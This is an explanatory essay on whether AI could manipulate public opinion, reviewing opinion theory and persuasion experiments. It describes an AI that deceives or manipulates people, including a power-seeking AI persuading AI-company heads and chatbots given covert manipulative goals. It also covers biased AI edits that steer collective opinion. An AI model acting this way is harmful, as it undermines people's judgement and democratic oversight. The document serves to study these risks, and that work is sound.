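# How advanced AI could manipulate mass publics: personalised persuasion and influence through elites

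## Persuasion, manipulation and how mass opinion forms

Mass persuasion is the attempt to change what a large part of a population believes, supports or does. People have repeatedly feared that someone would use new media to control public opinion. In the 1930s and 1940s, many observers expected mass-circulation newspapers, radio and film to bring totalitarian domination. The political scientist John Zaller (1992) recalls in *The question of elite domination of public opinion* that early survey research then found much smaller media effects than people had feared. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have revived this fear because one system can argue with millions of people at once and answer each person's objections.

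An AI system, or a person or government in control of one, could try to change a whole population's opinions by two routes. The individual route is to persuade people directly, one by one. The elite route is to influence the people and institutions from which they take their views. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) gives the main reason for thinking that AI changes the choice between them. Until now, a new idea had to spread from some people who then persuaded others, but a system that could persuade millions directly might shift mass opinion in a short time. The effect of either route depends on whom it reaches, how much their opinions change, how long the change lasts and what counteracts it.

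### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing someone's belief, attitude or action by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement rather than giving them reasons they can inspect. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) classifies both rational persuasion and manipulation as forms of persuasion.

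Suppose a chatbot tells a voter what a proposed railway would cost, names the audit behind the figure and argues that buses would be a better use of the money. This is rational persuasion because the voter can check the figure and reject the argument. The chatbot would be manipulating the voter if it made up the figure, or if it told a voter who had mentioned an ill mother that anyone who loved her would oppose the railway.

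Real conversations mix rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Philosophers also disagree about how to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those that see it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. It also finds a problem with defining manipulation as hidden influence, because nagging and guilt trips seem manipulative even though the target can hardly fail to notice them. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, makes a similar point about the "Daisy" advertisement of the 1964 US election, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion. Many writers treat the advertisement as a model case of manipulation, yet it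 is hard to say what was deceptive about its appeal to fear. It is also hard to classify someone who states only true facts but picks them to suit one side.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them one way, and the rest read cards that also leaned to one side. In some conversations, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear. In others, they gave it only the covert goal and told it not to deceive. In the public policy studies, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue under the first instruction and 8.8% under the second. Both versions moved people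 more than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two. In the finance and health studies, the manipulative instruction made the model more effective on some measures.

Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because a changed answer doesn't show whether a sound argument, a manipulative cue or both caused the change. Researchers also may not do real harm to participants in order to study it, so the investment funds and food supplements in these studies were fictitious. Most experiments therefore measure persuasion and provide only indirect evidence of manipulation.

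### Receiving, accepting and calling to mind

Some forecasts predict that future AI will be superhumanly persuasive, but even such a system would have to deal with how people form opinions. The most influential account of this is Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. "Every opinion is a marriage of information and predisposition", he writes in the chapter *Information, predispositions, and opinion*. Predispositions are the values and loyalties a person brings to an issue. Most of the information citizens get about public affairs comes from people they will never meet.

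His receive-accept-sample model has three steps, which Magazinnik, in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, a set of MIT lecture slides, lays out in Zaller's own axioms:

- *Receive.* The more a person engages with an issue, the more likely they are to come across messages about it and understand them.
- *Accept.* People resist arguments that clash with their predispositions, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. Someone who does not know that a proposal comes from the party they dislike has less reason to reject it.
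- *Sample.* When an interviewer asks for an opinion, people average over whatever considerations come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily.

A consideration is any reason for favouring one side of an issue. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argue that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues and have not formed a settled opinion before they are interviewed. When researchers asked the same Americans the same questions six months apart, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer, and about 30% would have done so by chance. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of respondents said they would let communist reporters into the United States, but the figure was 73% among those first asked about letting American reporters into Russia.

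Zaller (1992), in *Basic processes of "attitude change"*, describes attitude change as a shift in the balance of a person's considerations that makes one answer more likely over the long run, rather than as a conversion. This is a reason for caution about experiments that question people minutes after they talk to a chatbot. The chatbot's arguments are then freshest in their minds, and some of the measured change may fade once they recall other considerations.

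The model also explains why close attention to politics cuts both ways. A person moves only if they both receive a message and accept it, so the chance of moving is the chance of receiving multiplied by the chance of accepting what one has received. Here are some invented figures for people whose values run against a message:

| Attention to politics | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting, once received | Chance of moving |
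|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Middle | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| High | 95% | 20% | 19% |

The most attentive people hear nearly every political message but reject most of them. The least attentive would accept most messages but hear very few, so people in between change their views most. Zaller's best example is the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed American liberals followed the louder pro-war message and became more supportive of the war, while highly informed liberals picked up a new antiwar cue and turned against it. This split would be odd if people had simply been reasoning their way to a view. When leaders of all parties agree, the attentive have no cue to resist, so the model predicts that they will follow most closely.

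Some tests contradict part of Zaller's model. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, examined Canada's 1988 election, which was fought over a free-trade agreement with the United States. As the model predicts, politically aware voters were more likely to receive the parties' messages: 65% of the most aware third knew where the parties stood, against 30% of the least aware third. But among voters who had received the messages, the more aware were no better than others at matching their opinion on free trade to their predispositions. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that in a hotly debated campaign, anyone who hears the parties' messages can connect them to their own values. Feldman, Huddy and Marcus (2013), in *Limits of Elite Influence on Public Opinion*, likewise found that opinion in the months before the Iraq War did not follow the model's predictions, and argue that people can sometimes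 judge information without a leader's signal. The evidence is therefore stronger for the model's claim about who receives messages than for its claim about who resists them. If the Canadian result is typical, a highly visible AI campaign on a familiar issue would meet resistance even from people who seldom follow politics, but a less visible one on an obscure issue might not.

### Opinion leaders, elites and cues

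People hear many messages second-hand. In 1944 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues, who had studied how voters in an Ohio county made up their minds, proposed that ideas pass from the mass media to opinion leaders and from them to everyone else. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed this theory, known as the two-step flow, in 1955. Opinion leaders follow the media more closely than the people around them and pass on their own interpretation with the news. In an older model, media messages acted on each listener directly, like an injection. Later researchers added more steps because opinion leaders themselves draw on several sources.

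An opinion leader may be a workmate or a well-read aunt. Elites are a much smaller group: politicians, parties, officials, journalists, media owners and the heads of platforms and AI companies, whose choices affect many people. The distinction matters for measuring effects, because a chatbot that convinces the aunt may also influence her family through her, and a trial that surveys only her won't measure that effect.

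Elites matter in three ways, and only one of them requires anybody to trust them.

An elite cue is a signal that a trusted leader or party holds a position, with or without reasons. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) restates his argument that many citizens, faced with more issues than they can study, adopt the stance of the political figures they trust most. He cites polls in which Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the US budget deficit an important problem in 2007, under a Republican president, while Republicans were more likely to do so in 2011, under a Democrat. The reversal was largest among the best informed. But such opinions can be shallow, and Zaller accepts later evidence that partisans often repeat their party's line without giving it much weight when they vote.

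People can follow a cue without being manipulated. A voter who has found a party reliable over many years may have good reason to trust its position on a trade treaty. Hochschild (2013), in *Should the Mass Public Follow Elite Opinion?*, holds that whether the public should follow elites depends on the case, and that it matters whether the public sometimes refuses. A cue becomes manipulative when, for example, the leader lies about what a policy does or someone fakes the endorsement.

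Elites also choose what people see. Editors decide which stories to run, and platform companies decide how to rank them. Issues that get more coverage tend to seem more important to the audience, an effect communication researchers call agenda-setting. In Zaller's terms, this selection governs which messages people can receive and which considerations are fresh in their minds when they answer a question. The people who make these choices can do so without taking a public position or being known to the audience.

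Finally, elites decide policy, whatever the public thinks at the time. Noggle distinguishes psychological manipulation, which works on people's minds, from situational manipulation, which changes their circumstances. For example, a party that redraws electoral districts in its own favour can win more seats without changing how anyone votes. Similarly, an AI system that shaped a minister's decisions could change a country's laws without changing public opinion.

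Leaders who ignore the polls may still be deferring to the public. President Kennedy told a journalist in 1963 that the United States had no chance of staying in Vietnam, but that he could not give it up to the Communists and win re-election. Polls at the time showed no deep commitment to Vietnam among voters. Kennedy feared what Zaller, using a term from the political scientist V. O. Key, calls latent opinion, which is the view voters will hold at the next election, after the other side has made its attacks. Anyone trying to steer a leader would also have to overcome that fear.

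### How researchers measure an effect

Suppose 2,000 people will rate a carbon tax from 0 to 100. First, a computer picks 1,000 of them at random, the treatment group, and invites them to chat with an AI that argues for the tax. The other 1,000, the control group, get no invitation. Afterwards, the treatment group rates the tax 54 on average and the control group rates it 50. Because the groups were chosen at random, their averages would otherwise have been about equal, so the effect is 4 percentage points (pp) on the scale.

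Researchers also report pp as a difference between two percentages of people. If 46% of the control group and 49% of the treatment group favour the tax, the effect is 3 pp in the share of supporters. An average shift on the scale does not convert into a change in the share of supporters. If everyone in a group moves from 60 to 64, the average rises by 4 pp but the number of supporters stays the same. To compare studies that used different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread. With an SD of 25, a shift of 4 pp is 0.16 SD.

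Suppose that only 400 of the 1,000 people opened the chat, and that the invitation had no effect on the other 600. The 4 pp is the intent-to-treat effect, the average over everyone in the treatment group, including people who never saw the message. Because the whole effect came from the 400 who opened the chat, the average effect on them was 10 pp (4 ÷ 0.4).

The control group in Akbulut and colleagues' study read one-sided cards, so the results show what a conversation adds to a written argument, rather than how the chatbot compares with reading nothing.

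Most experiments with chatbots come close to measuring the effect on those reached, because the researchers pay people to talk to the chatbot. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports an average shift of about 10 pp on a 0–100 scale in a British experiment with more than 42,000 people, and argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. If a campaign could bring only 2% of an electorate into such a conversation, the same effect would shift the electorate's average by 0.2 pp. A party leader whose announcement reached 60% of the electorate and moved each listener by 1 pp would shift it by 0.6 pp.

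## Theoretical arguments for mass manipulation by AI

Anyone who expects AI to manipulate whole populations needs a reason to think either that it will hold the attention of far more than 2% of voters or that winning over a few well-placed people would be enough.

### Persuading everyone

In an October 2023 post, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). The post gave no reasons, but the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes had already set some out in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021).

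Barnes argues that canvassers and advertisements change few votes, while friends and partners probably influence people much more because they spend so much time together. No human campaign can give every citizen that much attention, but AI companions, tutors and assistants could. They might therefore have a large effect on opinion even if they were no more persuasive than a charismatic spouse.

Developers could also train an AI system to persuade people quite cheaply. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay participants for 30 million ten-minute chats, and the system could learn from the opinions they reported afterwards. It wouldn't have to change anyone's mind permanently in one conversation, as long as people trusted it more than other sources and came back before the effect wore off.

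Barnes sets a demanding test for "highly competent persuasion". A person who knows that the AI may lie and show them fake videos talks to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if there is an even chance that the person will trust it more than other sources for the next few days. Barnes gave a 15% probability that this would become possible at least a year before AI could make long-range strategic plans. She gave 30% each to a companion with the influence of an opinionated partner and an assistant that people let filter their news. She called these "very made-up numbers".

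Her premise about time looks more plausible now than it did in 2021. In the October 2025 Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman said that 10% of the world would use ChatGPT that week. But people spend some of their time with it on requests unrelated to politics, such as asking for recipes.

Other steps are weaker, and Barnes points out several of the problems herself. Only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, which would be odd if brief messages could easily convert people. A system trained on what people report straight after a chat might also learn to produce agreement that soon fades. And Barnes expects companies to train chatbots on users' approval, which would teach the chatbots to tell people what they want to hear and so harden their existing opinions. To move a population towards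 a chosen opinion, someone would have to make the system push in one direction, and users would have to keep using it.

The argument that AI could manipulate mass publics doesn't depend on superhuman skill at persuasion. Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that language models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and that what is new is the scale on which they can hold conversations.

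AI might also manipulate the public without chatbots. In a comment on Barnes's report, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes a more "mundane" scenario. AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubles the effect of propaganda, because journalists, speechwriters and the designers of recommendation algorithms can fit their content to each reader. Ideologies whose supporters have these tools then spread at the expense of the others and become more dogmatic. Kokotajlo's figures are illustrative, and double a small effect may still be small. His conclusion also depends on unequal access. If supporters of rival ideologies had equally good tools, their efforts might partly cancel out.

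### Persuading a few people who matter

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on an online forum about AI risk, argues that an AI seeking power could begin by persuading very few people. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took over states with merely human abilities. An AI could back several ambitious people at once, then concentrate on those who made progress. The essay's first candidates are the heads of AI companies, who tend to be optimistic about AI and, like anyone, are biased towards what they helped to create. Through such a company, an AI could influence software used almost everywhere and talk to nearly a billion people.

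The essay began as a reply to a friend who argued that there is something like an efficient market for power. In the friend's view, people notice and resist when someone gains power in a strange new way, whereas software stays open to an attack until someone repairs it. The essay argues that this resistance has failed in past crises, and that AI may cause a crisis through unemployment.

The essay concedes that famous dictators are a biased sample, since most people with such ambitions fail. Backing many candidates helps only if their chances of success are largely independent. With an invented success rate of 1% each, 100 independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. But as the friend argues, if the exposure of one attempt put everyone on guard, the other 99 would become much harder. The historical cases involved parties, armies and wars as well as persuasion, so they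 don't show how much persuasive skill alone would achieve.

Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, describes a more gradual process in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. As AI takes over their work, people lose the power to strike or refuse. They also find it harder to tell what is going on, so they fail to notice or resist when a small group gains control. In one of Hadshar's scenarios, the United States still holds elections, but parties use biased AI systems run by large technology companies to choose their candidates. Voters pick whoever offers the best handouts. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and shape what people believe, for example about whether AI systems deserve rights.

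Hadshar thinks some narrower groups are probably more important checks on concentrated power than the general public, and asks how journalists and the Supreme Court will get their information in 10 or 20 years. Qureshi asks why anyone would believe what an AI told them about powerful people. Hadshar answers that events and content may come too fast for anyone to follow without AI to filter them. People might stop using flagrantly unreliable systems, so she worries more about less obvious bias.

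The most serious difficulty is that almost everyone would lose from such an outcome and so has a reason to prevent it. Hadshar accepts this and adds that AI might help the majority to coordinate. She also says she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving, so her larger conclusion depends on AI eventually doing most human work. A biased AI research assistant could mislead journalists and judges while they still had their jobs, so her concern about them does not depend on that assumption.

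### Why a government might want a divided public

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a ruling elite in control of persuasive AI might prefer an evenly divided public to the largest majority it could win. The result depends on the model's assumptions, which may not hold for a real government.

In the model there are two possible policies, 0 and 1, and *p* is the share of the public that supports policy 1. In each period, events determine which policy the elite prefers. The elite can carry out a policy only with majority support, though it may choose freely if opinion is exactly split. Before the decision it can pay to shift support from *p* to a new level, *p′*. Large shifts are disproportionately expensive, so moving 20% of the public costs more than twice as much as moving 10%. The elite chooses *p′* to get the highest value of *V*:

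Vₛ(p) = max over p′ of { u(p′, s) − c(p′ − p) + β [π V₁(p′) + (1 − π) V₀(p′)] }

Here *s* is the policy the elite prefers now, and *u* is the elite's benefit, a fixed amount *H* if it gets that policy and zero otherwise. The cost of the shift is *c*. The part in square brackets is what the elite can expect from next period onwards if it starts from *p′*, where *π* is the probability that it will then prefer policy 1. The factor *β*, between 0 and 1, makes future benefits count for less than present ones.

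To see how this works, take a government that values getting its way at 100 units a year and pays *x*²/10 units to shift support by *x* percentage points. It wants to build a dam, and 70% of the public agrees. There is an even chance that next year it will want to cancel the dam, and it would then have to bring support down to 50%. Over the two years, with no discounting, its options include these:

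| Plan | Cost now | Expected cost next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave support at 70% | 0 | 20 (half of 40) | 20 |
| Lower it to 60% | 10 | 5 (half of 10) | 15 |
| Lower it to 50% | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The best target is about 63%, at a total cost of about 13. So the government pays to turn people against a dam it is building, because a smaller majority will be cheaper to reverse. Kunievsky proves more generally that a single elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split.

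Cheaper persuasion strengthens this pull. If 90% of the public supported the dam, the cheapest way to prepare for a reversal would cost about 53 units. That is worse than an even chance of losing 100, so the government would leave opinion alone. If persuasion cost half as much, the government would bring support down to about 77%.

Kunievsky next models two elites with opposite preferences who take turns in power. Suppose the government knows that its opponents will take over next year, and that they too value getting their way at 100 units. The opponents would pay to shift opinion by up to about 32 points, so they could easily overturn a majority of 70%. The government now does best to *raise* support to about 82%, just beyond what its opponents could profitably reverse. This "semi-lock", as Kunievsky calls it, works only while persuasion is fairly expensive. At a quarter of the price, the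 opponents could afford to reverse even unanimous support. In his simulations of longer contests, very cheap persuasion again brings opinion to an even split.

The model leaves a lot out. It assumes that an elite can buy any level of support at a known price, and that opinion then stays put until somebody pays to move it again. If much of the shift faded within a year, an elite would have less reason to pay for it in advance. Real governments also carry out many policies without majority support. Polarisation here means only that a population is close to evenly divided on one question, not that the two sides hold extreme views or hate each other. Kunievsky notes that the model omits the damage division can do, such as political violence. A government that feared such damage would have a reason not to divide its public.

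### A small bias in everyone's posts

Opinion could also shift without anyone trying to shift it. Altman said in the Conversations with Tyler interview that if the whole world talks to one model, it might subtly convince people of something with no intention behind it. He was more worried by this than by chatbots triggering psychosis in a few people.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, study a related case in which AI edits what people write to each other, as a LinkedIn feature did for more than two years. They gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics and asked for social media posts that kept the original voice and meaning. They then used classifiers, programs that sort texts, to score how strongly each text supported or opposed its topic. All the models introduced biases. Google's Gemma 3, for example,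 made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism. The edits tended to shift posts towards the opinions the models gave when asked directly, but the correlation was only moderate (0.41). The models gave favourable opinions of atheism but edited posts against it, so a company that tested only its model's stated opinions would miss this bias.

To work out what such edits might do to a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapt the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which people repeatedly average their own starting view with what they hear from their neighbours:

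xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

The left-hand side is person *i*'s opinion in the next round. *λ* is their stubbornness, the weight they give to their starting opinion, xᵢ(0). The rest of the weight goes to their neighbours' opinions, and *W* determines how much each neighbour counts. *f* is the change that the AI makes to the neighbours' opinions before they reach person *i*. Without AI, *f* leaves them as they are.

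Imagine three friends who rate school uniforms from 0 to 100. Anna starts at 20, Ben at 50 and Carla at 80. When updating their rating, each gives 20% weight to their starting view and 80% to the average of the other two's latest posts. An AI editor makes every post 2 points more favourable.

| | Starting view | Final view without AI | Final view with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20 | 46 | 54 |
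| Ben | 50 | 50 | 58 |
| Carla | 80 | 54 | 62 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 58 |

The 2-point bias eventually moves everybody by 8 points. After one round the average is 51.6. The friends' next posts start from these warmer views, the AI adds another 2 points, and the average rises to 52.9. It keeps rising by smaller steps each round until the pull of their starting views balances the push from the AI.

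In the version that Tsirtsis and colleagues analyse, the edits pull each post part of the way towards a fixed opinion instead of adding a constant. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the final shift in the average equals the AI's initial bias multiplied by

(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

where *m* is the share of the original opinion that survives an edit. With *λ* at 0.2 and *m* at 0.9, the multiplier is about 2.9. As *m* approaches 1 it approaches 4, as in the example. They also simulated a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using the biases they had measured in Gemma 3. When 60% of the users let the AI edit their posts on abortion, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the initial bias. The shift was largest where the population was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the minority.

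A platform could choose such a bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the instructions behind "Explain this post", a feature on X in which the chatbot Grok adds context to users' posts. They used 78 old posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, and had another AI model classify the 1,170 claims that Grok produced. Grok supported the pro-choice posts in 35% of its claims and opposed them in 10%. It supported the pro-life posts in most of its claims and opposed them in 4%. The researchers traced the difference to a guideline to challenge "mainstream narratives". When they removed it, they found no significant bias. The two routes can therefore work together, because whoever writes a platform's instructions can influence what many individual users read.

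The edits and Grok's claims were measured in AI systems, but their effect on opinion is still a prediction, since nobody in this research read the edited posts and reported a changed view. The simulated users who adopt the AI also accept every edit, although a real user might reject one that overstated their opinion. People in the model give a post the same weight whether or not it clashes with their values, whereas in Zaller's account, people who notice such a clash tend to resist the message.

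### Are people too hard to persuade?

Altman's interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has developed this objection into a theory, which he explains in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Communication can last in a species only if it benefits both speakers and listeners on average. If listening had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening. Humans rely on each other's information far more than other apes do, and Mercier argues that they can do so safely because they check what they hear and who is telling them. He calls these checks "open vigilance".

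On this view, people are more likely to reject a true message than to accept a false one. Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday*, quoted in Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we’ve been misinformed about misinformation*, states that changing people's minds takes "long-established, carefully maintained trust, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments". His interviewer objected that these defences evolved among people who knew each other, not for a world of professional marketing. Mercier agreed that there is a mismatch, but thinks it mainly makes people too sceptical. Vaccine-hesitant people, for instance, have generally heard accurate information somewhere and rejected it.

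This is a good argument against expecting a flood of AI-written propaganda to convert a country, but a weaker one against expecting chatbots to persuade people in conversation. Mercier says people are stubborn partly because they can't exchange arguments with those who try to convince them through the media, and that among friends and colleagues they mostly change their minds when they should. A chatbot can exchange arguments with everyone. It could also earn trust by being right about things that people can check. An assistant that was reliable on 99 questions and slanted on the hundredth would still be worth listening to on average, so the evolutionary argument doesn't guarantee that people would stop listening.

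*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) proposes that conversational AI may get past people's vigilance without deceiving them, because it has characteristics that people never had to assess before. For example, a human needs some effort and knowledge to give a patient, fluent explanation, but a language model can produce one almost effortlessly. This is a hypothesis, though some experiments count against a very optimistic view of vigilance. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI can persuade people of conspiracy theories.

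Mercier also doubts that people simply believe prestigious or charismatic leaders, so his objection applies to influence through elites. But a trusted politician or newspaper already has some of the credibility that a new chatbot would have to earn.

In the two mathematical models, greater vigilance would make opinion more expensive to shift or people more stubborn. If Anna, Ben and Carla gave 60% of the weight to their starting views rather than 20%, the AI's 2-point bias would move them by 1.3 points instead of 8. Only measurements of real people can show which figure is more realistic.

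## Experiments on conversations with persuasive AI

Most experiments on persuasive chatbots follow the same plan. Participants rate how much they agree with a political statement, talk with a randomly assigned chatbot that either tries to change their view or discusses something neutral, and then rate the statement again. Researchers compare the two groups' final ratings, adjusting for each person's first rating. The neutral chat matters because talking to an AI, or answering the same question twice, might itself change some answers.

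Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, used this design with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and collect their fee, but they stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. A 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted readers' views by 6.1 percentage points, while a conversation with it shifted participants' views by about 9 points. Smaller studies have not always found that conversation helps. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes research in which conversations and highly customised messages worked no better than a single basic argument.

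### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied the models' size, instructions and post-training (further training that shapes how the finished model behaves), as well as the personal information the models received.

| Change | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the original training | 1.6 pp |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.5 pp |
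| Choosing replies with a reward model, in open models | 2.3 pp |
| The same method in commercial models | 0.6 pp |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 pp |
| Personalisation | 0.4 pp |

To separate the effect of size from that of post-training, the researchers gave identical post-training to a set of open models, which anyone can download and modify, and found that the larger ones were reliably more persuasive. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by 11.8 pp, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5 pp) or Grok 3 (9.1 pp), although those two models are probably much larger.

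The reward model, a second AI model that scores possible replies, was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 to about 9 percentage points, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most persuasive conversations brought no significant gain. The reward model's improvement was modest, but it needed far fewer conversations than the 30 million in Barnes's example, so a group without a large company's resources could copy the method and avoid that company's safeguards.

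The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 pp, while models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 pp. Two techniques that psychologists recommend did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

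Personalisation added little, with no method adding more than 1 pp. In one version, the model received the participant's initial rating and their explanation of it. Other versions used these details, together with age, gender, party and similar facts, in the model's post-training or in the reward model. This result suggests that the same arguments tend to work on most people, though other experiments have tested personalisation in different ways.

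Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 percentage points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who disagreed with it at the start.

### Chatbots against advertisements and skilled people

Campaigns already have advertisements and canvassers, so it matters whether chatbots work better. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested 12 models during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*, reports that chatbots in this research and in the large British experiments often outperformed television advertisements. But Lin and colleagues took their figures for advertisements from earlier experiments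 with different participants and settings.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots directly with a campaign video. In August 2025 they showed some participants a 30-to-60-second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents, while others discussed the policy with one of four chatbots. The video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 pp and the chatbots by 20.3 pp. When the chatbots argued against a higher minimum wage, they shifted the share by 13.6 pp, compared with an estimated 5.9 pp for an advertisement from an earlier study. These figures are changes in the share of people, unlike the average shifts in the British experiments.

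The chatbots' advantage may come partly from the extra time people spent with them. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words, far more than an advocate can say in a minute. Advertisements also reach people who would never start a political chat with a chatbot.

In a second experiment in November 2025, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing opinion. After allowing for changes in the control group, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 18.7% of people, OpenAI's GPT-5 15.6%, Google's Gemini 3 14.7% and xAI's Grok 4 11.8%. All four had larger effects when they argued for the liberal position. This may reflect the participants rather than the arguments, because the people the chatbots tried to move to the left were different from those they tried to move to the right.

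Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against people who had trained for the task. In four experiments, 6,923 participants held 18,978 typed conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included the best 87 of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The top performer in each of these groups could win £1,000.

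| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

The researchers found no convincing evidence that any individual was better than the AI. They then invited the debaters back, and 43 of them spent eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. This coaching improved their effect by 1 percentage point, which was not statistically significant, and the AI still led them by 4.1 percentage points.

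Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies reduced its lead more than coaching the human debaters did. The debaters had written 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, whereas the AI had produced 294 in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

The result may not carry over to speech, which canvassers and debaters normally use. At 150 words a minute, an AI would need about two minutes to say what it had typed almost instantly. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, reports on an experiment that the political scientist Ethan Busby led in May and June 2025. AI callers argued with about 4,300 Americans about spending on defence or on aid to the poor. Men's and women's voices were about equally persuasive. Female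 listeners tended to be more open to changing their minds, and people changed their views more on defence than on aid. *The Sound of Persuasion*, an abstract from Busby's laboratory that apparently describes the same experiment, adds that female voices lost influence when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. The experiment compared AI voices with each other, so it doesn't show whether an AI would be more persuasive than a human caller.

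### Is it the number of claims?

Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Hackenburg and his co-authors argue from both sets of British experiments that AI persuades mainly because it can produce so many of these claims so quickly.

In the 2025 experiments, instructions that led models to make more claims also tended to make them more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. The newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when the researchers told it to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Differences in claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all the versions tested, and 75% among commercial models. These are correlations, however, and an instruction to use facts may also change a model's tone or the quality of its arguments.

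A stronger test slowed the AI down, which cut the number of claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation and the persuasive effect by 4.2 percentage points. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how well their partner understood them. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, the AI no longer had a significant advantage over humans.

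But their own figures also suggest that the number of claims isn't the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of four to five. The slowed AI made about 12, yet it was no more persuasive than they were. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or participants may have valued something else in the debaters' writing.

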